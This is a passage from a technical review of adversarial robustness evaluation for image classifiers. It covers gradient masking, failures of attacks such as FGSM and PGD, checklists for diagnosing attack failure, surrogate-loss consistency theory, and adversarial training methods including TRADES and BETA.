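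The first reason is that the loss starts close to zero. Many of the images that FGSM failed to change had a loss below 10⁻⁸. Large weights inflate the logits, and ordinary training does little to prevent this unless it includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The best remedy was to lower the loss against the second most likely class instead of raising the loss against the true one. For the multiplied cat picture, the loss against "dog" is 100, and its gradient has full strength.

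Another cause is that the network's gradient can change abruptly. An attack can switch a ReLU on or off, or change which input a max-pooling unit passes on, and the original gradient is then wrong for the new set of active units. On a small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM attack of size 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan used smooth substitutes for these units when computing gradients, but left the network's predictions unchanged.

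The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Lee and Chandrakasan tried the remedies only on images that the model still classified correctly after the plain attack. For attacks with random starts, they gave the plain version the same total number of tries to keep the comparison fair.

| Network and data | Attack | Plain | Near-zero loss fixed | Kinks smoothed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
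| Small network, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 28.66% | 9.93% | 26.92% | 6.89% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 6.26% | 0.10% | 6.11% | 0.07% |
| WideResNet-28, SVHN (house numbers) | FGSM | 49.74% | 45.46% | 39.69% | 34.30% |
| WideResNet-28, SVHN (house numbers) | PGD | 4.06% | 3.73% | 3.79% | 3.69% |
| WideResNet-50, TinyImageNet | FGSM | 19.78% | 3.36% | 18.24% | 2.88% |
| WideResNet-50, TinyImageNet | PGD | 2.02% | 0.40% | 1.58% | 0.36% |

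FGSM suffers most, since it has only one gradient to rely on and takes its whole step at once.

The third cause is that the attack takes too few steps. A network trained with increasingly strong weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy under five-step PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0.12% for a network without weight decay. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%. A better starting point can partly make up for taking few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan measured how the gradient changed over a short random move and started PGD in the direction of that change, along which the loss is likely to curve strongly. With the same five gradient computations in total, this lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and a related method lowered it to 3.60%.

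These failures can distort comparisons between models. Under one l2 attack, a CIFAR-10 network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.14 points more robust, but fixing the near-zero loss and the kinks cut the difference to 0.41 points. The measured robustness of adversarially trained networks changed much less, with the accuracy of one under PGD falling from 65.58% to 64.82%.

The remedies do not find every error. For one small MNIST network, an exact but compute-intensive search had found a true robust accuracy of 52.40%. Plain PGD gave 54.96% and the improved version 54.09%, so the improved version still missed errors on about 1.7% of the images.

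### Defences that obscure the gradient

Some defences mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose robustness to attackers with full access to the model had been claimed but not proved. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which take three forms.

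Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding is flat almost everywhere, like the staircase function that Goodfellow used against CLEVER. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the prediction and a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradients point in a useful direction, but they are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

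Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices at test time. One defence resizes each image to a random size and pads it randomly with zeros, so a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The defence's designers had considered a stronger attack of this kind but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

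Exploding and vanishing gradients arise in very long computations. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, and differentiating through this procedure gives unusable gradients. Athalye and colleagues skipped the procedure in the backward pass by treating its output as equal to its input.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
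|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The perturbation budgets are the same before and after, so only the attack improved. Adversarial training alone, as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding therefore made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained on examples from a weak attack. Of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, only Defense-GAN partly withstood the new attacks, which succeeded against it on 45% of images.

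### Loss surfaces with many peaks

Even when the gradient exists everywhere and has no rounding problems, following it can lead to a low local maximum of the loss. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its attacked copy. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, up from 1.5% for the previous best defence.

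Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a released model with the defenders' own code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 was enough to lower its accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack left 0.6% accuracy at the claimed budget of 16/255, and an untargeted attack left 0.1%. Around some images, the loss surface was bumpy and unusually low near the original. (Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.)

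*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko et al., 2018) studies two methods from the paper discussed above that need less computation. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of unperturbed images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at a perturbation budget of 0.3, with step sizes on the same scale.

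| Training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same, with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. Mosbach and colleagues plotted each image's final losses and marked 2.30 (ln 10), the loss above which a ten-class model must misclassify the image. In the hard cases, most runs ended below that mark and a few ended above it, whereas the losses on Mądry and colleagues' networks were tightly clustered.

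Adversarial logit pairing did better on MNIST than the two methods that need less computation. Even without adversarial training, it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues are unsure whether its small advantage over adversarial training is real robustness or another distortion of the loss surface.

### Gradients that pull in different directions

The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class and one that lowers the logit of the true class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the attack can move in the wrong direction when the two parts conflict and one is much larger.

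In their example, the input is a single number that the attacker can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the rival's only a little. This raises the margin loss, so PGD moves right, but the prediction is still correct at the edge of the budget. The error is on the left, and an attacker who tried only to raise the rival's logit would have found it.

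The margin decomposition attack initially treats the two parts of the margin loss separately. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either only raises the rival class's logit or only lowers the true class's, alternating between restarts. It then maximises the whole margin loss. Four defended CIFAR-10 models had 61% to 73% accuracy under PGD, but only 39% to 45% under this attack. Giving PGD more restarts had much less effect. On the model that had seemed most robust, running 400-step PGD from 100 starting points lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%.

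Ma and colleagues trace much of the problem to label smoothing, which three of the four models use. Label smoothing spreads part of the target probability evenly over the wrong classes instead of assigning it all to the true class. This tends to flatten the wrong classes' logits around each image, so the true class's logit dominates the gradient. To test this explanation, they trained otherwise similar CIFAR-10 networks with and without heavy smoothing.

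| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing shows no robustness benefit for the adversarially trained network under the better attack, although it appears to add almost six points when the network is tested with PGD alone.

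### What a loss curve can diagnose

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that masking the gradient can stop an attack without removing any of the misclassified inputs. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluator has tried to find out why it failed. Plotting the loss at each step is one way to look for the reason. Running standard attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings on earlier defences.

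If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates this check. It tracks the best loss found so far at every step and flags the attack as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total change. The paper cites two published defences whose designers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

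If the loss curve stays flat from the start, the model may be robust or the gradient may be useless. Pintor and colleagues therefore check whether the gradient at the original image is exactly zero, which catches severe saturation and many shattered gradients. They also measure the loss at 100 random points very close to the image. If the loss at these points differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow, and the attacker should average the gradient over random draws.

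The curve can also reveal a programming error. An attack may pass through a misclassified input and end at a correctly classified one. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular software libraries always returned the last point, so it discarded misclassified inputs it had already found.

Increasing the budget is another way to check whether the attack is working. A larger budget allows all the inputs that a smaller one does, so a competent attack should find at least as many errors. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so the error rate should reach 100%. If it levels off below that, the attack is failing.

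Attacks that do not use the model's gradients should not beat attacks that do. Athalye and colleagues point to the thermometer-encoded network with adversarial training, which kept 80% accuracy under its designers' gradient attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. The logit-squeezing network kept 70.6% under default PGD and 54.1% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the loss at randomly chosen points. SPSA therefore showed that default PGD was too weak, but it was still much weaker than well-tuned PGD, which cut accuracy to 5.0%.

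Athalye and colleagues list two more warning signs. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or random sampling may find errors where gradient attacks find none. The first sign is absent in catastrophic overfitting, where the one-step attack fails and the iterative one succeeds.

A model can also pass all of these checks and still be much easier to fool than it looks. Ma and colleagues applied the checks to the four models with imbalanced gradients. The table gives error rates at a budget of 8/255, except in the column for unlimited PGD.

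| Training method | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | PGD, unlimited budget | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 23.06% | 27.52% | 24.80% | 100% | 63.54% |
| Feature scattering | 22.60% | 31.36% | 28.20% | 100% | 63.35% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 28.90% | 39.05% | 36.00% | 100% | 63.39% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 27.29% | 40.14% | 37.90% | 100% | 65.81% |

PGD beats FGSM and SPSA on every model, and its error rate reaches 100% when the perturbation size is unlimited. A search of 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed found no errors. These tests show no sign of gradient masking, yet the true error rates are at least 1.6 to 2.3 times what PGD found.

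Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still came to treat the signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

A gradient-free attack is an independent check only if it also avoids whatever weakened the gradient attack. SPSA still works by increasing a loss, so an unsuitable loss weakens it too. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with their two-stage loss, the adversarial interpolation model's error rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3%.

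## Does training against loss-raising inputs lower the error rate?

Adversarial training runs an attack during training, so that the model learns to keep its loss low on attacked inputs as well as on ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual form, which is to choose the network's weights to

minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

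In each training step, an attack such as 10-step PGD first perturbs every image in a small batch while the weights stay fixed. The trainer then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next attack on the same image starts over because the old perturbation was tailored to the old weights.

Training against loss-raising inputs lowers the error rate under attack, as the RobustBench figures in the first section show. But this training minimizes the loss rather than the error rate, so it isn't obvious why it should work, or how many of the remaining errors come from the choice of loss.

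### Why an upper bound suits the defender

Raising an upper bound on the 0-1 loss does not guarantee the attacker an error, but lowering it does help the defender. Any error within the budget puts an image's highest cross-entropy at ln 2 or more, so the earlier bound on the error rate also covers the worst case:

robust error ≤ average worst-case cross-entropy / ln 2

If the average worst-case loss is 0.10, an attacker can cause errors on at most 14% of the images, and reducing that loss to zero also reduces the robust error to zero. This holds even if the input with the highest loss is classified correctly.

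The inequality holds for any number of classes, as long as the attack finds the true maximum. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate in this objective voids all guarantees on robustness. The bound can still be very loose. In Durgule's Fashion-MNIST experiment, a mean loss of 0.388 under attack allowed errors on up to 56% of the images, but the attack caused errors on about 15%.

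### When the attack finds only part of the rise

PGD may stop at a point where the loss is below its maximum. The trainer then lowers an underestimate of the worst-case loss, and an underestimate does not limit the number of errors. If s is the average amount by which the attack falls short of the maximum, the guarantee becomes

robust error ≤ (average loss found + s) / ln 2

Suppose the attack finds an average loss of 0.10 but misses another 0.50, which is s. The upper limit on the robust error is then 87%, instead of the 14% it would be if the attack missed nothing. Training lowers the loss that the attack finds but doesn't stop s from growing. In catastrophic overfitting, the network lowers its training loss largely by increasing s.

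Mianjy and Arora (2023) write in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that earlier convergence proofs for adversarially trained nonlinear networks covered only the attack used in training, not how close that attack came to the worst case.

### Does the lowest loss give the lowest error?

The upper bound is most useful when the worst-case loss can get close to zero. If some errors are unavoidable, the loss has a positive minimum, and the defender needs to know whether reaching that minimum also minimizes the error rate. A loss is called consistent for a data distribution if, whenever the average loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, their error rate also approaches its minimum.

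Calibration is the same requirement as consistency, but applied at a single input with fixed label probabilities. Without an attacker, the two are equivalent for the usual losses, because a classifier can choose its score at each input separately. An attacker can move many inputs to the same point, so the score there affects all of them. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that calibration is then still necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient.

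Most of the theorems concern two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes one score and predicts its sign. The loss is φ(m), where the margin m is the score times the true label. The logistic loss, which is the two-class cross-entropy, is φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)). Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic loss does.

This guarantee fails when there is an attacker. Bao and colleagues reported in 2020 that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. A year later, Awasthi and colleagues challenged parts of that analysis and extended the study to other kinds of classifier, but also found that convex losses fail. Meunier and colleagues then proved that no convex loss is calibrated under attack when the classifier can be any function.

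The papers also count a score of exactly zero differently. Bao, Awasthi and their colleagues treat it as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that this would make convex losses fail even without an attacker. For a single input whose label is +1 half the time, a score of zero minimises any convex loss. This convention always counts that score as wrong, although predicting the same label every time would be wrong only half the time. Meunier and colleagues therefore count a score of zero as a prediction of +1.

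### A small example in which a convex loss fails

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a counterexample with two inputs, A and B. They are equally common and close enough that the attacker can change either into the other, and each has the label +1 half the time. No classifier can have an error rate below 50%, and one that makes the same prediction for every input has an error rate of 50% even under attack.

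The table compares three classifiers under the worst attack. The last column uses the non-convex ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1. This loss is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for larger margins.

| Scores | Robust error | Logistic loss | ρ-margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 50% | 0.813 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 everywhere | 50% | 0.693 | 0.995 |
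| 0.01 at A, −0.01 elsewhere | 100% | 0.698 | 1.000 |

Against the classifier in the last row, the attacker moves every input labelled +1 to B and every input labelled −1 to A. Every prediction is then wrong, but by a tiny margin, so the logistic loss is 0.698. The classifier in the first row makes half as many errors but has a higher logistic loss. If the scores in the last row shrink towards zero, the logistic loss approaches ln 2, its lowest possible value here, while the robust error stays at 100%. The ρ-margin loss avoids this because it assigns a score near zero about twice the loss of a firm guess.

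Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only way consistency can fail. For a continuous loss that never increases with the margin and tends to zero, the loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), over all scores α, is below φ(0)

When the two labels are equally likely, some nonzero score α must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss cannot meet this condition, because its value at zero is never above the average of its values at −α and α.

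The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), is not convex, but it also fails to be calibrated, because its average over two equally likely labels is ½ for every score. Meunier and colleagues showed that shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)), with τ above zero, makes it calibrated, and Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the shifted loss is also consistent. With τ = 1, the average loss is 0.73 at a score of zero and about 0.5 at scores far from zero.

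The ρ-margin and shifted sigmoid losses flatten out for large negative margins, so a badly misclassified image provides little or no gradient for training. The logistic loss keeps a slope close to −1 for such images.

### Convex losses on a particular data set

The counterexample rules out a guarantee for every data distribution, but a convex loss may still be consistent for a particular one. In *Adversarial consistency and the uniqueness of the adversarial Bayes classifier*, Frank (2025) shows that if the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible robust error.

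This allows several optimal classifiers, provided that their disagreements don't matter. Take any two of them and the region where their predictions differ. Every way of assigning labels within that region must also be optimal. In the example above, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere are both optimal, but predicting +1 at A and −1 at B is always wrong under attack, so the condition fails. (Frank and Niles-Weed's original version spreads the data evenly over a ball, so it does have a density.)

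Equivalently, the condition holds if, under some optimal attack, the attacked data has zero probability of landing where both labels are equally likely. For this reason, Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes the known failures as fairly atypical.

The same paper also studies how fast the error falls as the loss approaches its minimum. Without an attacker, the excess error (the amount above the lowest possible error) is at most a constant times the excess loss, defined the same way. For the logistic loss, the constant is smaller when the labels are clearer. It is 2.7 if the more likely label always has a probability of at least 90%, rises to about 50 if that threshold is 60%, and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 50%. Frank proves that a linear bound also holds under attack if the labels remain clear enough after an optimal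 attack. For other distributions where a convex loss is consistent, the bound depends on the distribution.

Meunier and colleagues show that if some classifier has no robust error, any loss that is calibrated without an attacker is also consistent under attack. Photographs are probably close to this case, since changing each colour value by at most 8/255 seldom makes a cat look like a dog to a person. If so, the convexity of cross-entropy does not explain why the best networks reach only 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

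### Real networks are a restricted class

These theorems assume that the classifier can be any function, that the trainer knows the whole data distribution, and that the attacker always finds the worst input. A network of fixed size can represent only some functions, which can break consistency even without an attacker. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues that minimising a convex loss over two-class linear classifiers can give an error rate close to 100%, even when another linear classifier makes almost no errors.

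H-consistency is the corresponding property for a restricted class of classifiers H. It compares the loss and the error with the best values available within H. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* that neither worst-case cross-entropy nor the TRADES loss has this property in general. They suggest this may explain the large gap between ordinary and robust accuracy.

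Their alternative starts from the loss rise. For two classes, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest loss rise. If the slope of φ is never steeper than ν, the loss cannot rise by more than ν times the fall in the margin. The trainer therefore minimises

φ(m) + ν × (largest fall in the margin within the budget)

This loss penalises large drops in the margin that barely raise the cross-entropy, which can happen when the model is confident. With more than two classes, Awasthi and colleagues measure how much the attack changes the differences between the true class's score and the other classes' scores.

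"Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness" proposes a new training loss and proves an H-consistency bound for it, which limits a network's excess robust error in terms of its excess loss. The bound also contains a term that training may not remove. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and no extra training data, networks trained with the new loss had higher robust accuracy than those trained with TRADES, and their advantage on unperturbed images was even larger. These results support the new loss, but they don't show that H-consistency is the reason for the improvement, because the two losses also penalise different changes in the network's output.

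### How TRADES splits the error

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from the fact that the robust error has two parts:

robust error = error without an attack + share of images that are right at first but have an error within the budget

The second part is the accuracy drop under a perfect attack. TRADES uses a separate loss for each part:

L(x, y) + (1/λ) × the largest difference between the predictions at x and x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

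The difference compares the full lists of class probabilities, and a smaller λ puts more weight on stability. The second term does not use the true label, so it also discourages the network from changing its prediction on images it already gets wrong. In that respect it is closer to adversarial vulnerability than to the accuracy drop.

The lack of a general guarantee has not stopped TRADES from working well. It is the loss behind Bartoldson and colleagues' networks.

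### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a goal other than raising cross-entropy. The attacker runs BETA, the class-by-class search described earlier, and the defender still lowers cross-entropy at the input BETA returns.

If the search is perfect, this gives a tighter bound than standard adversarial training. Whenever an image has an error within the budget, BETA finds one, and the cross-entropy there is at least ln 2. This loss also cannot exceed the highest cross-entropy within the budget. Hence

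ln 2 × robust error ≤ average loss at BETA's points ≤ average worst-case cross-entropy

In the three-class example from the section on missed errors, standard training would train on the correctly classified input, and BETA training would train on the misclassified one. The two methods' objectives are identical when there are only two classes.

Mianjy and Arora make a related change for two-class networks. Their attacker maximises a reflected loss, −ln(1 + e^m), which is the logistic loss with the signs of its input and output reversed. This loss never exceeds the 0-1 loss, so the attacker raises a lower bound on the 0-1 loss while the defender still lowers an upper bound on it.

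For two classes, both losses rise as the margin falls, so the same input maximises both, and their gradients point the same way but differ in size. At a margin of 4, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.018 and the reflected loss a slope of −0.982, so an attack whose steps scale with the gradient starts much faster with the reflected loss. PGD with steps of fixed length would follow the same path under either loss, apart from rounding. This may be why Mianjy and Arora find that reflecting the loss makes little difference to the test performance of trained models.

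The main benefit is a proof that adversarial training can make the robust error as low as desired in networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, whatever their width. Leaky ReLUs scale down negative values instead of setting them to zero. For the proof to hold, a linear classifier must be able to separate the data with every input at least a distance γ from its boundary, and the l2 budget ε must be smaller than γ. The number of weight updates needed grows as 1/(γ − ε)², so training takes longer as ε approaches γ.

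The theorem counts only errors in which the network's output, after rescaling its weights to a standard size, is wrong by more than a chosen threshold. The threshold can be arbitrarily small with a suitable initialisation, but it reaches zero only for linear networks. The assumptions also guarantee that a classifier with no robust error exists, which is the case where convex losses are already consistent. The proof's contribution is to show that PGD and gradient descent can find a good network in this setting, and that PGD finds a strong enough attack.

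### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it goes on too long. Robust accuracy on test images often peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting in 2020.

Robey and colleagues plot accuracy, so their curves show that the robust error rises but not how much the robust loss rises with it. A rising test loss alone would not establish an increase in the error rate, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks showed.

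The table covers ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each cell gives the accuracy of the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, then that of the last checkpoint. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The number after BETA is the number of attack steps in training; the other methods used ten. The final column gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks tested (FGSM, two versions of PGD, BETA and APGD).

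| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | APGD | Lowest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71%, 83.21% | 46.74%, 39.90% | 44.36%, 42.62% | 43.64%, 39.45% |
| TRADES | 81.64%, 81.42% | 47.85%, 42.31% | 43.34%, 41.33% | 43.34%, 40.97% |
| MART | 78.80%, 77.20% | 49.08%, 41.12% | 45.00%, 42.90% | 44.81%, 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 | 87.02%, 86.67% | 44.02%, 43.22% | 41.44%, 41.02% | 41.44%, 41.02% |
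| BETA, 10 | 85.37%, 85.30% | 45.67%, 45.39% | 44.32%, 44.12% | 44.32%, 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11%, 81.72% | 49.96%, 48.67% | 45.27%, 45.25% | 45.27%, 45.25% |

With PGD training, the error rate under 10-step PGD rises from 53.26% to 60.10% by the last checkpoint, while the ordinary error rate rises by only half a point. The measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network loses less than two points. But its last checkpoint has 42.62% accuracy under APGD and 39.45% under 40-step PGD, so APGD must have missed errors on at least 3% of the images. The lowest accuracy across the attacks is the best available estimate. By that measure, the networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART lose between 2.4 and 4.2 points, and the one trained with BETA loses less than half a point.

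So BETA training seems to prevent robust overfitting here. Its benefit is smaller with early stopping. At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA training is 0.7 points more robust than PGD training and half a point less robust than MART, although it has the highest ordinary accuracy of the three. It also needs 90 gradients for each CIFAR-10 image, compared with 10 for PGD.

### Is the wrong surrogate to blame?

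Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of training against an attacker who maximises the wrong loss. The table is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence for the cause because BETA training changes more than the attacker's loss. It also searches each wrong class separately and computes many more gradients. Any of these three changes could make the attacked images more varied or harder to memorise. A fairer test would give PGD training the same number of gradients as BETA training, or give it the margin loss with a single search.

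The timing is also hard to explain. The attacker's loss is the same before and after the learning rate is cut, yet robust accuracy starts to fall only afterwards. A lower learning rate lets a network fit its training images more closely, so the timing is consistent with the memorisation explanation that others have proposed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding of a gap between the loss increases on training and test images also supports this explanation, because it suggests that what a network learns about resisting attacks may not carry over to new images.

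For now, memorisation seems the more likely main cause of robust overfitting, but misalignment between the loss and misclassification could also contribute. Late in training, a network might learn to spread probability over several wrong classes at the points PGD finds, while errors remain elsewhere within the perturbation budget. A two-class experiment would help test this, because with two classes the same perturbation maximises both cross-entropy and the margin. If robust overfitting still occurred, misalignment could not be the cause.

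### Which images need the full attack?

The standard objective allows the same maximum perturbation for every training image, and researchers disagree about whether images near the decision boundary should get more weight or weaker attacks. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested weaker training attacks with a ResNet-18 trained by PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They selected images that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. For those images, they reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or removed it.

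The final network was about as robust as before, and a suitable choice of perturbation improved its ordinary accuracy. The same cuts on the other images made the network much less robust. The images near the boundary cross it early in a full-strength attack, so their loss probably ends up high. Training on that high loss did little to lower the robust error, perhaps because the network could not have learned to classify such images correctly under attack at 8/255 anyway. The result also fits Fakorede and colleagues' proposal to give larger budgets to images that the network classifies confidently.

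Wang and colleagues' own training method uses a small fixed perturbation for images near the decision boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, such as crops or reflections, attacks both and blends the results. An added term trains the network to make its prediction for this blend match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. Wang and colleagues report that the method balanced ordinary and robust accuracy better than 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.
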